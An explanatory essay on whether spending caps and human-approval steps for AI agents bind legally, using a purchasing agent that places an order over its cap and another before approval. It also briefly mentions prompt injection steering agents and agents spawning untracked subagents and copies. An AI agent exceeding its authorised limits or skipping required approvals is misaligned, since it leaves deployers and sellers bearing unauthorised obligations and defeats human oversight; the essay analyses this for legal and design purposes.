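# Are Permission Limits and Human Approvals for AI Agents Binding or Only Procedural?

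## What it means for a limit or an approval to bind

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or websites. Companies use agents to write code, book travel, answer customers and buy supplies. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to use, usually restricts it with permission limits and approval steps. Permission limits, such as a spending cap or a list of systems the agent may enter, restrict what it may do. Approval steps require a named human to agree to an action, usually before it happens but sometimes afterwards.

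Agents sometimes exceed their permission limits or act before they have human approval. The action may then fail, go through without legal effect, or take full legal effect and leave somebody to pay for it. Lawyers, engineers, regulators and critics of human oversight give different answers about whether the limit or approval is binding, partly because they disagree and partly because they use the word "permission" for different things. Their answers also depend on whether they are considering the principal or the counterparty. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, usually the deployer. The counterparty is the outside person or business the agent deals with.

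In a simple example, a company's purchasing agent may spend at most $5,000 per order and needs a manager's approval for any order above $1,000. The agent places two orders. Order A is for $8,000, which breaks the cap. Order B is for $3,000, which is within the cap, but the agent places it before the manager has answered the approval request.

### How an agent's action happens

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as "place order" with a supplier, a product and an amount. Separate software receives the request and either carries it out or refuses. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompt.

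The checks come between the request and the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a request first passes through hooks, which are checks added by the deployer that can block the call. The software then goes through three kinds of rules in order and applies the first match: deny rules block the tool, ask rules require a person's confirmation, and allow rules let the call run without it. A hook that returns "allow" does not override a deny rule or an ask rule, and Anthropic says deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permissions. Calls that the rules don't settle can go to a function supplied by the developer, which may ask a person to decide while the agent runs.

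The sequence in which rules are checked can determine whether an agent waits for approval. Docker's *Permissions*, a guide for agents that run on that company's software, has the same three outcomes in a different sequence, with deny first, then allow, then ask. Suppose that rules can be based on amounts, and that the purchasing company writes an allow rule for orders up to $5,000 and an ask rule for orders above $1,000. Order B matches both. Under Anthropic's sequence the agent stops and waits for the manager, while under Docker's it places the order without asking, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

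When a person has to agree, the approval step normally comes last. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes a design in which the software pauses a particular tool call until someone approves or declines it, and a separate sandbox limits what the tool can access. The Model Context Protocol states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards makes this a recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"). The protocol lets application developers decide what form any human involvement takes.

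The company could put the $5,000 cap only in the agent's instructions, as "never spend more than $5,000." This is an instruction-only limit. The model will probably follow it, but nothing else prevents a larger order if it doesn't. Or the company could have software outside the model reject any larger order, which makes the cap an enforced limit. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, where instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

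South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe two ways to limit what an agent spends on a flight. A traveller could paste credit card details into the agent's prompt and tell it to keep to a budget, which relies on the model behaving well and on nobody tricking it. Or the agent could buy through a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that once an agent has powerful tools, instructions alone cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a document or other outside content steers the agent. They want software to check every action, when the agent requests it, against the authority the user has delegated.

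Order A can therefore only have gone out because the cap was only an instruction or because its enforcement had a gap. With Order B, the approval rule may have been a sentence in the prompt that the model didn't follow, or the software may have messaged the manager without holding the call.

### Four consequences of a breach

In the simplest case, software prevents the act. It rejects the $8,000 order before the seller receives it, so the order raises no legal question.

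An act that does happen may still be void, meaning it has no legal effect from the start. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the example of a will without the two witnesses that English law requires. The will has no legal effect even if the person meant every word of it. If Order A is void, there is no contract, even if there is a confirmation email and the goods are on a truck.

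The act may instead be voidable, meaning that it is effective until someone entitled to do so sets it aside. Hart describes something similar in the courts. A 1959 statute let English county courts hear claims to recover land with a net annual value of up to £100. If a judge made an order about more valuable land, the order exceeded the court's jurisdiction but still bound the parties, and was legally enforceable, until a higher court quashed it. Hart explains this by the need for public order, since people have to know their legal position in the meantime. If Order A is voidable rather than void, the company owes the price unless the order is set aside.

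Last, the act may stand, with someone held liable or punished for it. The seller keeps its contract, and the company pays the $8,000 and then holds responsible whoever set the agent up badly.

These outcomes can combine. For instance, a void order may still leave somebody liable for the seller's wasted shipping costs. It still helps to ask separately whether the order took effect and who pays for any losses.

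### Lacking a power and lacking a permission

Depending on the kind of rule, breaking it either voids the act or leaves the act valid but makes the person answerable for the breach. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out this distinction in 1913. In his table of legal relations, the opposite of a privilege (freedom to do something) is a duty, and the opposite of a power (the capacity to change a legal position by one's own choice) is a disability. People can hold a power that they have no permission to use. If a landowner promises a neighbour not to sell to a particular buyer and then does so anyway, the land still changes hands, because the landowner had the power to transfer it, and the neighbour has a complaint about the broken promise. Hohfeld analysed agency in the same terms, as the principal giving the agent legal powers over the principal's position.

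The company's cap, "The agent may spend at most $5,000 per order," can therefore be read in two ways, because "may" can refer to power or permission. If the agent has no power to commit the company to more, Order A is void. If it has the power but must not use it, Order A is a valid contract and someone is accountable for exceeding the cap.

Software makes the two readings easy to confuse. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat permission to do something and the power to do it as the same thing. One of their examples is the command that grants privileges to database users. A user without the privilege to delete a table cannot delete it. One exception is eFLINT, a programming language for norms. Its designers explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification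 language* (2025) that they wanted it to support both concepts, because someone who lacks permission to do something may still have the power to do it. The difference seldom matters inside a single database, but it does matter once an order leaves the company's systems and reaches a seller.

In the 1990s, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, two researchers on the logic of norms, distinguished practical ability, permission and institutional power. Someone has institutional power when an institution's rules give their act a further meaning, as when raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid. Artikis and Sergot retell the standard example, from the logician David Makinson, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. Church authorities forbid a priest to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. The priest performs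 the ceremony without the promise. He lacked permission but had the power, so the marriage is valid, though he may face a reprimand or worse. A priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry a couple but lacks the practical ability.

Artikis and Sergot wrote these distinctions into the rules of an online market for software agents. A buyer in this market has the power to accept any current quote from a seller, but does not have permission to accept one it cannot afford. In a sample run, one buyer accepts a quote of 23 for a book it cannot afford, and the contract still forms. The buyer pays only 13 by the deadline, so it loses its role as a buyer and its power to make further purchases. Order A would go much the same way if the $5,000 cap limited only permission.

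The rules for sellers show that a designer can set power and permission separately. In one version, a seller has the power to send a quote to anyone but is permitted to send each customer only ten unrequested quotes. An eleventh is still valid, so the customer can accept it, but the seller pays a fine. In another version, a seller has the power to quote only to customers who asked. An unrequested quote within the allowance of ten then brings no fine, but the customer cannot accept it. Artikis and Sergot conclude that there is no fixed relationship between power and permission, so the designer must decide for each limit which of the two it restricts.

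Hart argued that voidness is not a penalty. The theory he was attacking treated every law as an order backed by a threat, and rules about wills and contracts fit that theory only if voidness is the threat. He pointed out that voidness is sometimes welcome, since a defendant in a contract case may be glad to learn that there was never a contract. His stronger argument was that the rules have different purposes. A criminal law exists to suppress some kind of conduct, but the rule that a will needs witnesses does not exist to suppress unwitnessed wills, just as the scoring rules of football do not exist to suppress kicks that miss the goal.

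He also offered a test, which is to remove the consequence of breaking a rule and see what remains. A law against theft would still set an intelligible standard of behaviour without the punishment, but nothing would remain of the rule that a will needs two witnesses if a will without them were not void.

The test also applies to approval steps. If every order above $1,000 took full effect whether or not a manager approved it, an approval rule meant to give the agent its power would no longer exist. A rule meant to impose a duty would remain as a standard that people in the company could keep or breach, and they could still be disciplined for breaching it. People who argue over whether approvals are "binding" may well be using the word in these two senses without noticing.

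### Making a breach impossible, or punishing it

Neither sort of rule physically stops anything. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in a model meant for systems of AI agents. One layer of the model tracks what each agent can do at each stage of a process, and the other holds rules that switch powers and duties on and off. In their example, a broker who sells goods on an owner's behalf loses the power to sell on becoming insolvent. But the broker still has the goods, and if the owner has already given the instruction to sell, the broker can go ahead as before. Marino and colleagues call this an "illegitimate ability". No rule that withdraws powers can remove it. Someone has to change the process so that insolvency also takes away the practical means of selling.

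The proof is short because the model is defined so that a rule never disables an action. Marino and colleagues also leave open whether the insolvent broker's sale has its intended legal effect, which a buyer would want to know. The practical lesson is still sound. If a company lowers the cap in its purchasing policy from $5,000 to $2,000 and forgets to update the ordering software, it has reduced the agent's authority without changing what the agent is able to do.

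Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many software agents interact, use the term regimentation for designing a system so that violations cannot occur, as opposed to letting agents act and punishing violations afterwards. Regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out, and according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) it is often difficult or impossible to regiment every action. Artikis and Sergot add that the mechanism that blocks violations may itself be faulty, so a designer should plan for violations anyway. A $5,000 limit per order is easy to regiment because software can compare each order's amount with the limit, but a rule against overpaying is much harder because the software would need a way to determine a fair price.

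Blocking and punishing are only two of the four consequences. The other two, making an order void or voidable, don't require anyone to stop the order or be punished for it. A court, or another institution whose recognition matters, declines to treat the order as a contract or stops treating it as one. An engineer who thinks only of blocking and punishing will miss these outcomes, and a good part of the legal argument about AI agents concerns them.

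### Five answers for Orders A and B

Lawyers who start from agency law hold that Order A exceeds the agent's actual authority (the power that comes from what the principal told it). They say the same of Order B if the agent's authority depended on the manager's approval. In their view, such an order binds the company only if the company had led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent could place it (apparent authority), or if the company accepts the order later.

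Others start from the seller's position and treat whatever the deployer's system sends as the deployer's own act. On this view, both orders are valid, the company must pay for them, and its limits are an internal matter.

Many engineers count a limit as binding only when software enforces it, so the only consequence they consider is whether the limit makes a violation impossible. By that standard, a cap that let Order A through was only advice, and so was an approval step that failed to hold Order B.

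One view, which has support among regulators, is that human approval is part of the decision itself. On this view, Order B is incomplete and should be void or at least open to challenge. The same applies to Order A unless someone with the power to lift the cap actually considered the order.

Critics of human oversight suspect that the manager would have approved Order B without reading it. They expect both orders to stand in practice and the approval step mostly to determine who takes the blame.

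## The view that an act beyond the agent's authority is not the principal's act

Lawyers who start from agency law, the common law about people who act for others, read the $5,000 cap as a limit on power. In their view, an agent's power to commit the principal comes entirely from the principal. A company that tells its buyer to spend up to $5,000 has given the buyer power only up to that amount, so an $8,000 order binds the company no more than an order from a stranger using its letterhead.

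One argument for this view is that people owe what they agreed to in a contract, and someone who deals through an agent has agreed only to the kinds of deal they sent the agent to make. The view also makes it safer to delegate. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that an agent can use delegated power for more purposes than the principal allows. For example, a buyer with the company's card can spend everything on it. If agents were authorized to do everything they were able to do, nobody could lend out a card without risking the whole balance, and people would delegate much less. The gap between ability and authority is wide for an AI agent, since one with the login to a purchasing account can order whatever the account permits.

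### What the principal told the agent

American lawyers usually look up the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, although it is not a statute. Under its definition, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants it done. That belief must be based on what the principal has communicated to the agent.

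A cap in a finance manual that the agent has never seen, and has no reason to know about, therefore does not limit the agent's actual authority. A principal can revoke authority, but the revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. If a company lowers its cap from $5,000 to $2,000 and nobody tells its human buyer, the buyer can still commit the company to a $4,000 order. By the same reasoning, a lower cap in the company's policy would not reduce an AI agent's authority until it appeared in the agent's instructions.

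Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal expressly directed, and implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Someone who drives a package across the country for a principal may buy petrol on the principal's account but not sell a house. An auctioneer who sells a collection may accept bids even if the owner never mentioned them.

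If the wording is unclear, the agent must give it the meaning it knows the principal intends. If the agent doesn't know what the principal intends, it must read the wording as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances and its duty of loyalty to the principal. Suppose the manager has told the buyer that the $5,000 cap includes delivery. An order for $4,900 of goods plus $200 for delivery then exceeds the cap, even if other companies count delivery separately.

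In an Open Casebook exercise on agents who exceed their authority, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, adds a clause to the contract that sends Paul's claims over the bullying he suffered there to arbitration. No reasonable person would take an instruction to buy books as permission to give up a trial about an unrelated matter, so Adam lacks authority and Paul can ignore the contract. A variant of the exercise draws on a 2018 case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

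### Limits in a vague instruction

Most instructions are vaguer than a spending cap, so it may be unclear where an agent's authority ends. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example. At 3 p.m. a manager hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx overnight for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75.

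Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to use FedEx, because the job was urgent, the manager didn't say how to do it, and FedEx is an ordinary choice. The manager might have preferred to save $75, but the assistant had no way of knowing that. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion may regret it later but is still bound by the agent's reasonable choices. The view therefore protects deployers who write loose prompts only from acts that a reasonable reader of the prompt would have ruled out.

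Some acts do go beyond the agent's authority. An assistant who chartered a plane to deliver the document would have got it there on time, but could not reasonably have believed that the manager wanted this. Desai and Riedl also mention a hypothetical AI agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan. The ticket serves the stated goal but is well outside anything the user would have agreed to.

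An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), adds a $100 spending limit to the errand. An agent that pays UPS $95 when the Postal Service would charge $75 is probably still within its authority if there have been recent problems with the mail. An agent that spends $150 has exceeded its authority and may owe the principal the extra $50. The limit is less clear in a real example, where a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. "Buy eggs" normally implies a sensible price, but that price is hard to judge just after an outbreak of bird flu.

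Kolt explains that an agent can have a legal duty to seek clarification, and suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which would make them more likely to check. In an example he takes from an article by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell, or how it may market the products, so the agent could have many questions. But answering questions takes the principal's time, and answering all of them could be as much work as doing the job.

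### Dealing with the government

A private principal can still owe money on an unauthorised deal because of apparent authority. People who deal with the United States government get much less protection. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947).

In March 1945, wheat farmers in Idaho applied for crop insurance from a federally owned corporation. They told its local agent, a county committee, that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land where they had already sown winter wheat. The committee advised them that the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July. The corporation refused to pay because a regulation it had published in February excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter wheat land. The farmers had not known about the regulation, and apparently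 neither had the committee.

A jury awarded the farmers their losses and the Idaho Supreme Court upheld the award, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk" that the official has stayed within the bounds of his authority, even if the official did not know about the limit. The justices accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. According to OpenJurist, an online library of court decisions, 178 later decisions quote this passage.

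Four justices dissented. Justice Jackson wrote that a farmer who read the whole Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, would have no time to plant crops. The majority had quoted an old saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why the square corners should be "a one-way street".

The majority's reasons do not apply to private companies. One was that Congress sets the conditions for spending public money, and courts must respect them. The other was that publication in the Federal Register counts as legal notice to everyone, whereas a company's spending cap is in a prompt or settings page that no seller can see. The case would matter if a federal agency ran the purchasing agent and a published regulation contained the $5,000 cap. On the Court's reasoning, the seller could not then enforce an $8,000 order,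 even if nobody had put the cap in the agent's instructions.

Companies could copy part of the arrangement by showing their limits to sellers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register of AI agents and a signed electronic record of each agent's authority, which the agent would show the other side before they deal. That would answer some of Jackson's complaint, since a seller's software can check a spending limit much faster than a farmer can read the Federal Register. It would help only with sellers whose systems check the record.

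### Agents that start other agents

An AI agent with a large task may start other agents to do parts of it. In human agency law, such a helper is a subagent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Some acts cannot be delegated at all, and if an agent performs one of them, the principal has not performed it.

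The company in the example may never have considered whether its purchasing agent could start other agents. Implied authority would probably cover a helper that compares prices, if the software normally works that way. It is harder to extend that authority to a helper that can place orders itself. Either way, the purchasing agent cannot pass on more power than it has, so the $5,000 cap applies to every helper. The agent also could not order $4,000 of the same goods through each of two helpers, because a reasonable buyer would know that the company did not intend to let its agents avoid the cap by splitting orders.

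Often nobody could reconstruct who had authorised what. Blycha and colleagues point out that an AI agent can create subagents that disappear when the task ends, and copies of itself that carry on working, without recording the legal authority under which each one acts. The person responsible may not know that they exist. A company that sets up a subsidiary, by contrast, has to register it. Blycha and colleagues want each mandate to state whether the agent may create others and within what scope, and they want every new agent on the register before it first acts. They concede that their scheme would not register a copy run on hardware outside the scheme's control.

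### Whether software can be an agent in law

All these rules assume an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, both of whom must consent to it, and software cannot consent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* (2025), a guide from a British law firm, reaches the same conclusion for the UK, because an AI system is not a legal person and so lacks the capacity to act as an agent.

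In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues add objections that would remain even if a legislature changed the definition. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. An agent is also supposed to know whose orders to follow, but an AI agent receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell which comes from its principal.

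The test of reasonable belief is hard to apply to an AI agent because, as Kolt notes, researchers still cannot say with confidence what an agent "knows". Cheong and colleagues report that a model's written explanation is not a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, so the explanation may not help. If the purchasing agent had written in its log that the manager would surely want the $8,000 order despite the cap, a court would learn little from that entry about why the agent placed the order.

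The objection about consent is weaker than it looks. A dispute over Order A is between the company and the seller, and it depends on the power that the company gave the agent. The agent's consent matters mainly for the duties that the agent itself owes. Under the American Law Institute's rule, any person can ordinarily receive the power to affect someone else's legal relations, and the person's own legal capacity determines only what he or she personally owes. A teenager who is too young to be held to a contract can therefore make one for a parent's business. The rule still requires a person, but it shows that agency law can work with an agent who is hard to sue.

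Some scholars would go further and change the legal status of software. Desai and Riedl cite a 2011 book in which Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded that the law would have to accept legal personhood for artificial agents as they became more independent. Desai and Riedl oppose this because companies could use a separate legal person to avoid liability. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, rejects a more modest proposal, in which the company providing an AI service would be the user's agent and the AI system would be the company's subagent. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. An AI system can do neither, since it has no assets and follows its developer's instructions over its user's. The paper concludes that the provider should be the legal agent and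 take full responsibility for what its system does.

The company may still owe something for Order A even if software cannot be an agent. Kolt recounts that in 2006 Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared such software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If that comparison is right, the software's authority is irrelevant, as a fax machine's would be, because the company sent Order A itself and its cap was an instruction to its own equipment.

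The law has not settled the matter. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it was "unclear" whether, and in what circumstances, an AI agent's actions create binding obligations for its user or for the business that deploys it. Blycha and colleagues quote this warning from the November 2026 version of the filing.

### No agent to sue

When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the agent is liable to the third party for breach of warranty of authority, according to Singapore Law Watch, an online legal information service. Under this warranty, the law treats anyone who makes a contract for someone else as implicitly promising that they have the power to do so. According to Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, the Restatement applies this promise even if the agent acted in good faith and did not know that they lacked authority.

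Principals have remedies against human agents as well. Desai and Riedl list several, including refusing to reimburse the agent, withholding earned pay, and claiming punitive damages for disloyalty. These remedies give a human buyer a reason to check before spending $8,000.

These remedies don't work against an AI agent, which owns nothing. The seller in Order A cannot recover anything from it, and the company cannot claim back the $3,000 above the cap as the principal in the courier example could claim $50. This is a serious weakness in the view, because it is easier to excuse the principal when the seller can recover from the agent who made the false promise. A court could hold the deployer to the warranty in the agent's place, but damages for breach of warranty can include the profit that the seller expected from the deal. The company might then pay nearly as much as if the order had been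 valid, despite its cap.

### The rules as a standard for the deployer

Desai and Riedl agree that software is not an agent in law and insist that the comparison is only an analogy, but they still find the rules of agency law useful. They treat these rules as a specification that lists goals to meet and harms to avoid, which developers can satisfy with their own tools.

The test of reasonable belief can survive this change in part. A court would have to stop asking what the agent actually believed, but it could still ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions in the same circumstances. It could answer by examining the prompt and the situation, without any theory of how the model works. The answer would describe what the deployer granted, which is what a supporter of this view most needs to know. It would also solve part of the problem of multiple influences.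 If a software vendor had added hidden instructions to the purchasing agent, they would not count towards the company's grant, because the company never gave them.

Cheong and colleagues see a drawback in using the rules this way. A human agent exercises judgement, which a court can later compare with that of a reasonable agent. With an AI agent, the principal or provider has to supply the caution beforehand, through training, prompts or explicit rules. The legal standard becomes a "design specification" that somebody must write in advance, and nobody will anticipate every case like the ticket to Japan. They also cite experiments in which models missed their users' constraints, especially when there were several constraints or the conversation was long. These results are a good reason to expect breaches, but they don't make the boundary less clear, since people also break rules they understand.

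### Order A under this view

The company told its purchasing agent to spend at most $5,000 per order, so the agent had no express authority to spend $8,000. It had no implied authority either, because implied authority covers what the principal left out, and the company had stated the amount. A reasonable buyer might wonder whether the $5,000 included delivery, but could not think the limit allowed an $8,000 order. The order was outside the agent's actual authority, so the company owes the price only if the agent had apparent authority or the company accepts the order afterwards.

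A different message from the manager could change the result. Suppose a pump had failed that morning and the manager had written, "Get a replacement today, whatever it costs." A reasonable buyer might take this as lifting the cap for one order, or might think the manager had forgotten the cap and ask. The view gives no certain answer here for either an AI agent or a human buyer.

A principal limits an agent's actual authority by telling the agent what the limit is. In the original example, the instruction "never spend more than $5,000" therefore limited the agent's authority, even though no software enforced it. But the seller never saw that instruction. It received an $8,000 order from the company's own purchasing system, and it has no human buyer to sue.

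## The view that the deployer is bound whatever its internal limits say

Lawyers who start from the seller's position would still hold the company to Order A. They see a spending cap or an approval step as a private instruction from the company to its own software, and think the company should bear the consequences of a breach.

One practical argument for this view is that the company can prevent a breach of the cap much more cheaply than the seller can. The company chose the agent and decided whether to enforce the cap in software, while a seller who takes thousands of orders a day would have to ask each customer about its purchasing rules. The company also saves the cost of a human buyer.

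A hidden limit would also let the company, but not the seller, wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to keep an order. If the goods in Order A cost $10,000 a week later, the company would keep the order and not mention the cap. If they cost $6,000, the company could point to the cap, cancel the order and buy the goods for less.

The law can reach this result in two ways. Apparent authority treats the AI agent much like an employee who looked authorised. Attribution treats a system's action as the action of a particular person, so the order is the company's own act regardless of what the software was authorised to do.

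### Apparent authority

Under the American Law Institute's rules, a seller who relies on apparent authority must establish that it believed someone could act for the principal, and that this belief was reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did.

Apparent authority requires some conduct by the principal. This can be a statement, giving someone a job that normally carries certain powers, or paying for their earlier orders without complaint. The company in the example may have opened the account with the seller, connected the agent to it and paid forty invoices. The agent's own claims are not enough. If an unknown bot writes to a seller claiming to buy for the company, the company has done nothing to make that claim believable.

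The conduct must also have reached the seller and led it to reasonably believe that the agent could place the order. A seller can reasonably accept an $8,000 order from a customer that often spends between $6,000 and $9,000, but it should call the customer about an $80,000 order for goods the customer has never used. English courts also require the seller to have relied on the appearance of authority, because they treat apparent authority as a form of estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying what they led others to believe.

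The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property company's board never appointed a managing director, but it knowingly let one director, Kapoor, act as one. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them because he had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because the board had let Kapoor appear to be managing director, and hiring architects was within the usual powers of that role.

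A private cap reduces the agent's actual authority but does not affect any of these steps, because the seller sees the same account and payment history as before.

It is less clear whether software can have apparent authority. The American Law Institute's definition covers "an agent or other actor", so the actor doesn't have to be a legal agent, but its drafters were writing about people. A court could avoid this question by asking what the company led the seller to believe about its ordering system. If the company has paid for every earlier order from that system, the seller has good reason to treat the next one as genuine.

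### Approvals that outsiders may assume

Approval steps raise a further problem because an outsider may know that an approval is necessary but be unable to check whether anyone gave it. English company law dealt with this in *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856). The bank had lent a company £2,000 on a bond bearing the company's seal and two directors' signatures. The company's registered constitution let the directors borrow any sum that the members authorised by general resolution. When the bank sued, the defence was that the members had passed no adequate resolution.

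The bank won. The law then treated anyone dealing with a company as having read its registered constitution, so the bank could not claim ignorance of the requirement. But the constitution permitted borrowing on a condition rather than prohibiting it. The court held that the bank could infer from the bond's regular appearance that the members had passed the resolution.

Lawyers call this the indoor management rule, because it spares outsiders from investigating what happens inside a company. It does not protect an outsider who knows that the approval is missing or who ignores suspicious circumstances. Later courts also made clear that the rule does not itself create authority, so the outsider must still be dealing with someone whose position would normally carry the power in question.

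Order B looks much like the bank's loan. The agent could place a $3,000 order if the manager agreed, and only people inside the company could know whether the manager had agreed. But the rule comes from cases about company constitutions and directors, so a court would have to extend it to cover a purchasing policy and software. An American court would more likely reach the same result through apparent authority.

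### The order as the company's own act

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes for US states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers automated contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without review by an individual. That definition is wide enough to include a purchasing agent built on a language model.

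Under Ohio's version of Section 14, which the legal research service Trellis reproduces, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The company therefore cannot escape Order B merely by showing that no human reviewed it.

Section 14 removes only that objection. A contract "may" form without human review, but the section does not determine whether one forms when the software has exceeded its instructions. The official comments help the seller more. In them, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it and make that person generally responsible for the results. On that reasoning, the company itself placed Order A, and a company cannot lack authority to act for itself.

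Under a separate rule in section 10 of the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the error's effect if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. This plainly covers a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more widely, as letting people out of purchases that a shopping agent makes for them. It adds that providers cannot contract out of the rule, which gives them a reason to ask users to confirm each purchase.

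The wider reading is easier to defend when another company runs the shopping agent than when the shopper does. Neither reading helps the company with Order A, because the right belongs to individuals and no individual took part in the order. Section 10 leaves such cases mostly to the ordinary law of mistake, with one exception that businesses could use. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it.

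### The UN model law

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) approved a model statute on automated contracts for countries to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) published this Model Law with a Guide for legislators and judges. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

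Article 5, which resembles section 14 of the American Act, bars anyone from denying a contract validity "on the sole ground" that no natural person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. A contract can still be invalid on other grounds. In paragraph 45 of the Guide, UNCITRAL gives the example of a contractual requirement that a human take part in an action. If the company and the seller have agreed that no order above $1,000 counts without a named manager's approval, article 5 does not make such an order valid without it. The company's internal rule is different because the seller never agreed to it.

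Article 7 then sets the rules for whose act it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Courts are to identify this person objectively, from factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known about the particular action, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. For Order A, all of these factors point to the company.

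The Guide states that article 7 is "not intended to displace the law of agency", a sentence an agency lawyer might cite. UNCITRAL explains that the person who uses a system may be acting for somebody else, as when a procurement firm runs the software for the company. Agency law would then determine, as usual, whether the firm had authority. The explanation does not treat the software as an agent with authority of its own, and elsewhere in the Guide UNCITRAL calls automated systems tools with no independent will.

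Article 7 rules out the defence that the software did it, but leaves the legal consequences of attribution, including liability, to other law. The company can still argue under that law, such as the rules on mistake, that the order should not stand.

Article 8, which states may leave out when they enact the rest, supplies one such reason. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of the system's output. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the business did not expect it.

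Both conditions would be hard for the company to meet in Order A. Anyone who states a cap only in a prompt should know that models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so a court might find that a breach was foreseeable. A company that enforced its cap in software that then failed in an obscure way would have a stronger argument that the breach was unforeseeable. But it would still lose if the seller had no reason to know about the cap.

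The same is true if someone else caused the breach, because Article 8 extends to interference by third parties. That would presumably include hidden text that steers an agent into buying something. An honest seller could still keep the contract, and the company would have to pursue the attacker. A seller that planted the text would know that the company did not expect the order, so it could not enforce the contract. Without this exception, the view would reward sellers for designing pages that push agents past their caps.

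### Which countries have adopted it

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September lists enactments of many older model laws but has no column for this one, so it neither records an enactment nor rules one out. In a note from May of that year, UNCITRAL (2026) described the uptake of its electronic commerce texts as uneven, and its secretariat proposed combining them into a single text.

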